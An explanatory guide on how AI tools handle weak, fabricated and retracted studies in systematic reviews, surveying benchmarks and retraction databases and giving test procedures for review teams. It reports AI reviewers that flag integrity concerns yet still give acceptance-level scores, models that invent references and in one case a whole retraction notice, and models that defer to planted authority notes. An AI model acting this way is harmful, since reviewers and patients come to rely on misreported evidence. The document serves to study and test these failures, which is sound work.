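# Poisoned scientific literature and AI evidence synthesis: finding false studies and limiting their effect

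## Testing how an AI tool weighs study quality

A systematic review searches for every study on a question using a stated method, appraises those studies and combines their findings. The appraisal matters as much as the search. Reviewers give less weight to a randomised trial (one that assigns participants to treatments by chance) if it lost a third of its participants, and they describe a conclusion as "uncertain" when the only evidence is one small study. Language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) now do parts of this work. They read trial reports, summarise them and often draft the conclusion. Before relying on such a tool, a reviewer needs to know whether it discounts weak and doubtful studies or repeats what each abstract reports.

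The leading models score near the ceiling on MedQA and PubMedQA, two standard sets of medical questions, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). These scores do not show whether a model can weigh a bad study against a good one, because MedQA consists of licensing-exam questions and each PubMedQA question concerns a single abstract.

### MedEvidence

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) built a more direct test, MedEvidence, in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They started from 6,709 publications by Cochrane, a non-profit whose volunteer clinicians write systematic reviews of health care. They kept reviews that had twelve or fewer references and an abstract in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for every included study. Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education then turned individual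 conclusions from each review's results into questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another.

The permitted answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers ran an analysis but could not draw a conclusion from it. "Insufficient data" means that no study gave them enough to analyse. The annotators dropped any question that a model could not fairly answer from the text it would see. To be kept, a question needed usable numbers from studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's own analysis. That left 284 questions from 100 reviews, based on 329 articles, 114 of them in full text and the rest as abstracts. The annotators also recorded the reviewers' certainty in each finding, which Cochrane grades from very low to high on the GRADE scale.

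The model receives the studies that the reviewers used and has to reach the same verdict. Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, including GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek V3 and R1, several Llama and Qwen models, and versions with extra medical training. DeepSeek V3 did best, agreeing with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (95% confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong. Medical training usually made a model less accurate, reasoning models did not consistently outperform ordinary ones, and increasing size beyond 70 billion parameters improved accuracy little.

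Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", an answer they rarely gave. They tended to confuse "uncertain effect" with "no difference". This is a serious confusion in medicine because not knowing how two treatments compare is different from knowing that they perform alike.

One question that every model got wrong shows how this happens. During the COVID-19 pandemic, did daily testing of school pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case, instead of sending them home for ten days, lead to more, fewer or the same number of PCR-positive infections? The review had one relevant trial, whose full text was available. DeepSeek V3 found the trial's main result, an adjusted rate ratio of 0.96 with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.22, noted that the difference was not significant, and answered "no difference".

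The Cochrane reviewers had answered "uncertain effect" because the trial's interval ranged from a quarter fewer infections under daily testing to 22% more, and because PCR data for staff were available from only 76% of the control schools and 83% of the testing schools. DeepSeek V3 mentioned neither problem. It also based its answer on symptomatic infections, although the question covered all infections.

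Another of the 53 involves a basic error in analysis. A trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease found a significant improvement in the drug group and a non-significant one in the placebo group. This does not show that the drug worked better than placebo, because the trial never compared the two groups. The Cochrane reviewers compared them and found no difference. DeepSeek V3 repeated the trial's framing and answered "lower".

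Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. The worked examples support this, but some of the statistics are weaker evidence than they look. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when all the source studies agreed with the review's answer and 41% when none did. However, DeepSeek V3 itself determined which studies agreed, by answering from one study at a time, so part of the gap comes from the labelling method. Accuracy also fell as the reviewers' certainty fell, but "uncertain effect" answers are concentrated where certainty is low, so this is partly the same reluctance to say "uncertain", measured a second time. The scoring was also strict enough to mark one correct "Lower" as wrong because DeepSeek V3 had put asterisks around the word.

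A second set-up, which prompted the model to act as a Cochrane author and grade each study's level of evidence before answering, did not help much. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's score dropped by nearly 20%.

All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 62.4% is not a reliable figure for current systems. Cochrane reviewers had accepted every study in MedEvidence into a review, so the benchmark measures how models treat weak evidence and provides little information about how they treat invented evidence.

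*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) came closer to testing that second problem. Models were given the abstracts behind 81 published meta-analyses, which pool several studies' results into one estimate, and each model wrote the conclusion. A panel of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B) scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. The researchers then reversed the factual claims in every abstract and ran the task again. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 3.16 to 1.01, and o4-mini, Qwen3 8B and two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models also ended up near 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 2.10 with only the title, so it would have done better without the reversed abstracts. The test is harsh, because when every abstract is reversed a model can check them only against its memory, and these are older models. Still, a reviewer would hope that a model would at least warn that the abstracts might be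 wrong.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B, could grade the strength of evidence when asked. The models' stated grades were no better than chance, although a simple statistical classifier could partly recover the right grade from their internal activations. However, more than nine in ten of the graded claims took their grade from a trial's rank on an automatic risk-of-bias score, and the models received only a one-sentence claim, so even an expert could not have guessed many of the grades. The result is a reason to distrust a bare "moderate certainty" from a small local model, but it doesn't support much broader conclusions.

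### Risk-of-bias forms

Reviewers appraise a trial on a risk-of-bias form. Risk of bias is the chance that a trial's design or conduct distorted its result, assuming the report is truthful. Cochrane's first form, RoB 1 (2011), has seven headings: how the trial generated its random sequence, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether participants and carers knew who got which treatment, whether the people measuring outcomes knew, how the authors handled missing data, whether they reported all planned outcomes, and any other source of bias. Its successor, RoB 2 (2019), has five headings and 22 factual "signalling questions". A fixed algorithm turns the answers into a rating for each heading, and the worst of these is generally the trial's overall rating.

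Models assess risk of bias tolerably with RoB 1 but badly with RoB 2. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 200 trials by o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 with published human ratings. Kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 and from 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2.

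Trained human reviewers often disagree about risk of bias, so a model's low kappa against one team's ratings can partly reflect the unreliability of human ratings. Nyrhi and colleagues put typical agreement between trained people on RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20, and *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier estimates of agreement between humans that range from 16% to 81%. Two other results from Nyrhi and colleagues are stronger evidence against the models. Of the trials that humans had rated high-risk on RoB 2, o3 identified 55% and Gemini Flash 2.0 identified 5%. When a second author repeated the ratings in a fresh session, the models' new RoB 2 ratings agreed only moderately with their earlier ones, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.52.

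The models' errors on these forms mostly come from rating trials too harshly, which seems at odds with the credulity seen in MedEvidence. Three of the four models gave nearly every trial at least "some concerns". *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini on 100 trials. Accuracy was about 80% for random sequence generation, which can usually be judged from one sentence in the methods, and about 30% for missing outcome data. Where human reviewers had rated a trial low-risk for missing data, the models agreed only 19% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the models pass a trial if it contains a reassuring sentence and mark it down if it doesn't.

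Newer models follow the form's rules better but still struggle to complete the whole form consistently. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly chose whether to answer or skip follow-up questions 98.9% of the time, but it completed the entire form without contradicting itself in only 45.1% of cases. Across the five headings, its rating matched the one implied by its own answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time, and those rates multiply to about 47%. Most of the loss comes from the second heading, which covers departures from the assigned treatment. A simple fix may be to have the model answer the signalling questions and ordinary code apply the algorithm.

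This would not fix the other fault that Huang and colleagues found. On a separate set of RoB 1 judgements, 35.5% of all answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct rating but supported it with a passage that did not closely match the one human assessors had quoted. Some of those passages may have been good evidence, but a reviewer still has to read them.

The largest models have had better results. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of papers on microbes and cancer, the GPT-5 family came closest to the experts' appraisals, although the small GPT-5 Nano misread technical terms and so marked papers down. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tests ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies. Both models matched the human reviewers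 completely on standard formatting items, but on participants lost to follow-up, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the senior reviewer less often than chance would predict.

Results like these go out of date quickly, and a paper's publication date is a poor guide to how recent the tested model is. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) came out in September 2026 but reports a RoB 2 study run between December 2024 and February 2025.

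Even a tool that filled in these forms perfectly could miss a fabricated trial, because the ratings are based on what the report says happened. Someone inventing a trial can write that a statistician generated the randomization sequence by computer, that a pharmacy held the codes, that placebo and drug looked identical, that two of 120 participants dropped out and that the paper reports every planned outcome. Each sentence is easy to invent and earns a "low risk" rating. An honest team in a busy hospital may have to report that 18% of its patients dropped out and that the nurses guessed who was on the drug. The form can therefore rank the fabricated trial above the real one, and in practice risk-of-bias ratings do not track trustworthiness. A model that fills in the form by looking for the right sentences will repeat this mistake more quickly.

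### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether AI reviewers would notice that a paper was entirely made up. They ran no experiments and had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results. Each paper used one or all of five tricks: extraordinary gains over rival methods, hand-picked comparisons, showy statistics, very polished presentation, and a proof with a hidden gap. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored the papers on a conference review form.

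Jiang and colleagues set the pass mark by running the same reviewers on 200 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They chose one threshold so that the reviewers' acceptance rate would match the conference's, about 32%. They set a second, more lenient threshold at the score above which human reviewers had accepted at least half of the papers. Fabricated papers claiming extraordinary gains passed 67% of the time at the first threshold and 82% at the second. Papers using the least successful trick, hand-picked comparisons, passed 32% of the time at the first threshold, about the same rate as genuine submissions, and 49% at the second.

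The most worrying result for a review team is that the AI reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and still passed the paper. o3 raised integrity concerns about roughly 38% of the extraordinary-gains papers, but still gave a third of those it flagged an acceptance-level score. o4-mini gave acceptance-level scores to all the extraordinary-gains papers it flagged, but it flagged only a handful.

Jiang and colleagues then added an explicit fabrication check to the review prompt. On a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. When detection was its only task, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. GPT-4.1 flagged no papers when the prompt combined review with the fabrication check.

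The test used machine-learning papers rather than trials, the reviewing models are now old, and no human reviewers read the fabricated papers for comparison. The mismatch between comments and scores is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere, because nothing in a review form requires a written concern to change the score. Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. An AI-assisted review can adopt the same rule for including studies.

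An AI reviewer's failure to find problems in a paper is also weak evidence that the paper is sound. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals with the judgements of 45 scientists. About 94% of the points that GPT-5.4 raised were correct, but it raised only 27% of the points that humans had listed. Claude Opus models raised 38 to 39% of the listed points, and 71 to 76% of the points they raised were correct.

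### What persuades a model

If models do not weigh methods well, early research suggested that they rely on relevance instead. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave then-current models conflicting web pages. The models favoured pages that closely matched the question and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone, which people care about. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) summarises this as favouring surface relevance over deeper reasoning.

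Work from 2026 finds that models now give considerable weight to labels of authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added one note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, this overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had previously got right, and notes that sounded more authoritative worked more often. They also found that deferring to a source and agreeing with the user are separate tendencies, so a vendor's claim to have reduced flattery is not evidence that its tool defers less to sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports a milder effect, with all the models tested preferring information with a named source to the same information without one. This matters for retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and reads them before it answers, because everything it fetches comes with a source attached.

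Studies conflict on whether a journal's name affects how AI models judge a paper. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, had eight models pick the best of ten computer-science papers for a query, then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between prestigious and obscure papers while leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. GPT-5.4 changed its pick in 22% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25% and Gemini 3 Flash in 27%. Venue was the strongest signal. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real or invented citations, and found that venue prestige made almost no difference.

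The tasks differ enough to explain some of this. A tie-breaker is more useful for choosing among ten papers than for judging one claim. The venue finding also comes from a pilot with three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), so it may not hold for the large ones. The 22 to 27% figure probably overstates the effect of prestige, because Jinadu and colleagues ran the models at default settings, under which a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. When they gave one mid-ranking paper an inflated record, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it slightly less often than chance would predict.

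Citations had a clearer effect. Khurana and colleagues found that adding any citation, real or invented, raised the average error rate in all seven models. Errors rose most when a true claim had an invented citation, by 20 percentage points in GPT 5.4 mini and 15 in Claude Haiku 4.5. With false claims, an invented citation made those same two models slightly more accurate. The direction of a citation's effect therefore depends on the model, and a citation doesn't always make a model more likely to accept a claim.

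The effect of professional tone is the hardest to measure. *BadScientist* included polished presentation among its tricks, and papers with that polish passed 44% of the time at the stricter threshold. How much the polish contributed is unknown because there were no unpolished versions of the same papers for comparison.

Instructions to ignore prestige help only if they are strong. When Jinadu and colleagues told the models not to consider fame, institution or citation counts, the three large commercial models changed their picks slightly more often than without the instruction. A stronger instruction to judge solely on the abstract cut changes across all eight models from 44% to 31%. With both instructions, the models' mentions of prestige fell much more than its effect on their picks, so reading a tool's explanations is a poor way to check it for bias.

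### What the guidance requires

In 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint position statement on the use of AI in systematic reviews and other evidence synthesis. Under it, reviewers remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use an AI tool if they can show that it will not undermine the review's rigour or integrity, and people must oversee it. They must also report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, which includes rating a trial's risk of bias.

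The statement supports RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for everyone involved, from reviewers to funders. Under RAISE, developers' main duty is to publish how they evaluated a tool, where it works and where it fails, in enough detail for a reviewer to decide whether to use it. Users should check that this evidence fits their own task, and test the tool themselves where it does not. Neither document sets a minimum standard for how sceptical a tool must be of weak studies, so a team that wants to show that its tool is sceptical of them will usually need to run its own test.

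### A test a review team can run

A small test takes a few days to build and can reuse material from the team's finished reviews. It needs four kinds of items.

| Item | What changes | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 flaw pairs | A real trial report, and a copy with one serious flaw written in | Lower rating and a less certain conclusion for the flawed copy |
| 20 prestige pairs | The same report with a different journal, authors and citation count | No change |
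| 10 repeat-report sets | One trial described in one paper, then in three | No gain in certainty |
| 30 known-answer questions | Conclusions from recent reviews, with the studies supplied | The reviewers' answer |

The team should choose flaws that a competent reviewer would always act on, such as assigning participants to groups by day of the week, having 35% of one group missing at the end, or comparing each group only with its own starting point. Everything else in the copy stays the same, including the headline result and the confident tone. The team should keep these doctored trial reports offline so that they don't circulate as real studies.

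The repeat-report sets test for a fault described in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), in which models give too much weight to several papers from the same trial. The study's prompt tells the model to group evidence by trial before judging it and to disregard the reputation of journals and authors. A team can adapt this prompt and check whether it works.

The best sources for the known-answer questions are reviews published after the model's release, which it cannot have memorised. At least ten of the thirty answers should be "uncertain" or "insufficient data". Otherwise, a model that always answers confidently will seem to perform well.

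The team runs each pair through the tool five times, using the exact prompt planned for the review, with a new session and a different document order each time. Because repeated runs of the same pair are not independent evidence, the team scores each pair once, as a pass if the tool behaves correctly in at least four runs. The repeats also show how often the tool changes its answer when only the session and document order differ. The team should compare the prestige result with that rate before attributing it to prestige.

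The test scores only the tool's decisions, so a tool that notes a flaw but leaves the rating unchanged fails the item. For the flaw pairs, the score is the percentage of flawed copies that the tool marks down minus the percentage of sound originals that it marks down for a serious flaw they don't have. A tool that marks down 80% of the flawed copies and wrongly marks down 20% of the originals scores 60 points. By the same rule, o3 in *BadScientist* scores 37 points with the combined prompt and 14 when detection was its only job, despite its 98% catch rate.

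A team should set its pass mark before it sees any results. One reasonable choice is 60 points on the flaw pairs, no more changes on the prestige pairs than on plain repeats, and at least seven right out of ten on the "uncertain" questions. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a test this small gives imprecise results. For example, 27 passes out of 30 is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. The test will detect a tool that takes findings at face value, but it will not distinguish a good tool from a very good one. Retracted papers and deliberately planted ones need separate tests.

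A tool that fails the test can still be useful for extracting numbers and locating passages while people do the appraisal. A pass applies only to the version and prompt tested. Vendors replace the model behind a product without much notice, so the team should record the version and date, and rerun a dozen of the pairs on the day the real work starts.

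## Checking for retracted studies

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. Unlike most warning signs of a false study, retractions are publicly recorded, and a short script can look them up for free. The check still often goes wrong because the public records are inconsistent and many AI tools answer without using them.

### How a retraction notice travels

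The journal publishes the retraction notice as a separate item with its own DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give each article). The publisher should then mark the original article as retracted and report the retraction to Crossref, the non-profit that registers DOIs for most scholarly publishers. Crossref stores the report in the notice's record, in an "update-to" field that holds the retracted paper's DOI.

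Many publishers never report their retractions to Crossref. When Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023, publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch had found 43,000, according to infotoday.eu's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. The two lists combined contained about 50,000 retractions, so even the larger one was missing about 7,000.

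Retraction Watch's staff collect retractions from publishers' websites, PubMed and other sources, and check each one by hand. Since January 2025, Crossref has provided these entries through the same programming interface as the publishers' own reports, with a "source" field to tell them apart. The entries can also be downloaded as a file, which is updated on working days. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) explains that each entry is a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a reinstatement. An expression of concern is an editor's warning that a paper may be unsound, and editors often publish one while they investigate. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* reports that Retraction Watch records these warnings only selectively. Its file is therefore a weaker guide to papers under suspicion than to retracted ones.

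The US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs PubMed, uses the notices that journals publish to identify retracted articles. Under the rules in NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, a retracted article gets the label "Retracted Publication" and a link to the notice. An article under an expression of concern gets a link but not the label. A partial retraction, which might withdraw one table or figure, counts as an erratum, so a trial can lose its main results table without being labeled as retracted in PubMed.

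Other databases do worse than PubMed at labelling retracted papers. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* checked 150 retracted papers in six databases in 2021. PubMed labelled all 150 as retracted. Web of Science labelled 59% of those it held and Scopus 50%, while CINAHL, a nursing database that many reviewers search, labelled none of its 23. In *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024) examined the 49,924 DOIs that at least one of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science listed as retracted in April 2023. Their records conflicted for more than one in five of these DOIs.

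Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote take their retraction warnings from Retraction Watch, so they miss any retraction that its database lacks. In *Retracted articles*, a 2026 post on Zotero's forum, a user described a paper that the publisher had marked as retracted on its own site and in Crossref on December 1, 2025. Zotero still showed no warning at the end of March 2026. This is one user's report, but it is plausible because a retraction that a publisher reports to Crossref doesn't necessarily reach the Retraction Watch file.

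Databases can also label papers as retracted when they are not. In *Retractions data update*, Portenoy (2024) told users of OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, that it had marked about 2,300 papers as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern. This happened because OpenAlex recorded four kinds of entry in a single yes-or-no field. It has since fixed the labels, but any tool that stores retraction status as yes or no can make the same mistake.

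A retraction notice can also be missing from the PDF. A copy downloaded before the retraction won't show it, and publishers don't always mark the new version. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study in emergency medicine in which only 39% of retracted papers carried a watermark. An AI tool that reads a folder of uploaded PDFs can therefore miss retractions unless it also looks up each DOI.

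Researchers keep citing retracted papers. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* reports that, in biomedicine, over 94% of citations made after a retraction give no sign that the citing researchers knew of it. In 2024 NISO, a US standards body, published *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*, a recommended practice for how publishers and databases should create, pass on and display retraction information. Because it is only a recommendation, a review team should still assume that any single source of this information has gaps.

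### Answering from memory

A chatbot can answer a question about a paper from what the model learned in training, or it can look the paper up and read its current status. If it relies on training alone, it will miss every retraction that came after the training data, and it also misses most of the earlier ones.

Training text is part of the reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, an open collection of scientific papers for training language models, for papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. About 48% of the retracted health and biology papers were in it. For 79% of those checked (115 of 145), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The 48% is approximate because the first quality check on the title matching failed. Commercial models also learn from news and web pages, but a model trained on this collection would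 usually be given the findings without any mention of the retraction.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, running offline, on 161 retracted papers that had drawn heavy attention on social media. All had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the journal had retracted it. The answer was no for 82% of the papers with GPT OSS 120B, 84% with Gemma 3 27B and 88% with DeepSeek R1 70B. These results are close to a best case, since less famous papers are mentioned less in training data.

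All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers. Independent guessing at their overall rates would have produced an overlap of about half a paper, so the models' answers were not just guesses. But all three missed 125 other retracted papers, so asking a second or third model adds little. When a model did report a retraction, its explanation was usually partly or entirely wrong. When it answered that a paper had not been retracted, it often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title and abstract, which suggests that it had relied on the prompt rather than on information from its training.

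False alarms were rare. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 sound papers from eight journals published by MDPI and got 55 false claims of retraction from full texts and 28 from titles and abstracts. Nearly half of the full-text queries produced no usable answer, but the error rate among usable answers was about 0.1%. For one sound mathematics paper, a model made up an entire retraction notice, including a journal, overlapping publications and an editor's statement.

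The false-alarm rate was much higher in a test that included author names in the prompt. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, as described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with one of the longest retraction records in the world, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly labelled as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

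The chatbots' answers were probably based partly on Boldt's name. Thelwall's prompts left out authors, so his models could not use an author's reputation. Suspicion of Boldt's other work is reasonable, but it belongs in an assessment of whether his trials can be trusted. A tool that reports this suspicion as a retraction is giving false information.

A model might make up for missing retraction data if it could spot the errors that led to the retraction. Thelwall tested this too, asking the same three models whether papers in the MDPI set contained clear errors of method. The models flagged too many papers to separate the flawed ones from the rest. Gemma 3 27B found "clear errors" in at least 97% of the papers in every journal, and the lowest rate for any combination of model and journal was 58%.

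### Tools that can search

Most chatbots and research tools can now search the web or a database of papers, so they can find retraction notices. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested how often nine free tools do so. Between June and September 2025, they asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The papers were the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted as of May 23, 2025. The first two questions used only keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles. The third gave the paper's title and author and asked for a summary, the fourth asked whether the paper had been retracted, and the fifth asked why.

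| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed when the question was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
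| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

The last three are products for researchers, and none of them handled any paper fully correctly. The all-or-nothing score probably underrates them, because a product that finds and summarises papers may be unable to answer a direct question about a paper's status. The overview column matters more to a review team, since it shows how often a retracted paper appears in an ordinary answer to someone who didn't know to ask about retractions. That rate ranged from 13% for Copilot to 53% for SciSpace, and two of the general chatbots did no better than Consensus and ScienceOS.

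A low figure in that column may mean that a tool detected the retractions and left the papers out, or that it never found the papers. Labenbacher and colleagues later tested the tools on sound papers for comparison, and the tools found them in up to 90% of cases, but by then the tools had newer versions. ChatGPT 4 also wrote the keywords for all the searches, which may have helped it.

Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, an answering tool for health professionals, separately because it covers only medicine. It did well on topic overviews but was fully correct on only 2 of 13 papers. A clinician may therefore be fairly well protected from retracted studies when asking it a general question, but is not when pasting in a title and asking whether that paper has been retracted.

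Fifteen papers are too few to rank individual tools reliably. A score of eight out of 15 is 53%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 75%, which includes the scores of every other general chatbot except Copilot. Thirteen of the 15 papers were medical and ten were among the most notorious retractions in science, so a tool could have done well using only news coverage.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a larger and less famous set of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" and asked three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 of its answers and recognised the retraction in 46 of those. Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognised it in 32. Since the questions asked for these papers, using one was a fault only if the answer didn't mention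 the retraction. That happened in more than a third of the ChatGPT answers that used a retracted paper and more than half of the Grok ones.

DeepSeek V3 invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. It drew on only one retracted paper, which would look like the best result in the study if nothing else were counted. Yao and colleagues also added 20 sound papers for comparison, and DeepSeek identified none of them and made up a reference every time. Any test for retracted citations therefore has to check that the other citations exist.

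### Vendors that added retraction data

Connecting a tool to retraction data can greatly reduce how many retracted papers it cites. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning a retraction. Consensus then began using retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version, so their result of zero for Consensus may predate the change.

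Tools also differ in what they do with a paper they have identified as retracted. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay rephrased the title of one retracted paper as a question and put it to several tools. Elicit's paper-finding mode and Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction. SciSpace, Undermind and scite's assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction, and Scopus AI left the paper out without saying so. Omitting the paper keeps it out of the answer but doesn't warn a reviewer who already has it in a draft. A test with one paper can also establish little about a tool, since Ai2 ScholarQA did well here but had 17 unflagged citations in the magazine's test.

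There is little evidence on the models of late 2026. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on two topics. It recommended a study of soy labels and taste that the journal had retracted in April 2017, and an immunology paper retracted in July 2024 for falsified data, which it called the "one authoritative citation" to use. Two examples picked by people looking for failures can't show how often this happens, but they do show that current products can still recommend retracted studies, even nine years after the retraction.

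A team can test how its own tool handles retracted papers in an afternoon. The team picks 20 papers in its field that journals have retracted in the past two or three months, since retractions that recent are unlikely to be in the model's training data. It adds 20 sound papers from the same journals and years, then asks ordinary questions about each paper's topic without using the word "retracted". If the tool finds the sound papers but doesn't mention the retracted ones, it is probably filtering them out. If it cites the retracted papers with a warning, it is looking up their retraction status. If it cites them without a warning, the team will have to do all the checking itself.

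*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring an answer as one minus the share of its supporting citations that are retracted papers cited without a warning. An answer with 20 supporting citations, three of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.85. According to the paper, a system citing broadly from PubMed would score about 0.998 without checking for retractions, because they are so rare. The score is informative only on questions where retracted papers cluster, so a vendor's figure of "99.8% retraction-free" is meaningless without the list of questions.

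### The procedure

The check should be a database query. A language model can write the script, but each paper's retraction status has to come from the database.

1. Collect the DOI and PubMed number of every study in the review, including secondary reports of the same trial. If the review reuses the pooled result of an earlier one, collect the studies behind that result too. Search by title for any paper without a DOI.
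2. Match the DOIs against the current Retraction Watch file and against Crossref. The notice and the paper have different DOIs, and the match must be on the paper's. Strip web prefixes and ignore capital letters, or true matches will fail. Crossref may list one retraction twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch.
3. Look up the same papers in PubMed. Besides the "Retracted Publication" label, search for "Expression of concern in" and "Erratum in", and read the errata, since partial retractions are among them.
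4. Open the publisher's page for every study that contributes to a main result. This takes a minute or two per study and catches notices that never reached a database.
5. Read the notice behind each match before deciding what to do.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 just before publication, and record the date of each run and of the Retraction Watch file.

The fifth step matters because journals retract papers for very different reasons. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* counted the reasons journals gave for retracting 12,651 papers. They cited mistakes or untrustworthy findings for 27% of the papers, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or rigged peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11% and invented or altered data for 7%. Some journals retract a paper to fix an honest error and then publish a corrected version, which the reviewer should use. PubMed links to it with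 the words "Retracted and republished in".

In other cases, the safest default is to leave a retracted study out of the analysis and list it, with the reason, among the excluded studies. If a study has an expression of concern, a sensible rule is to keep it out of the main analysis until the journal decides, and to report what the result would be if it were included. The team should write these rules into its protocol, because it is tempting to be lenient once everyone knows which conclusion the study supports.

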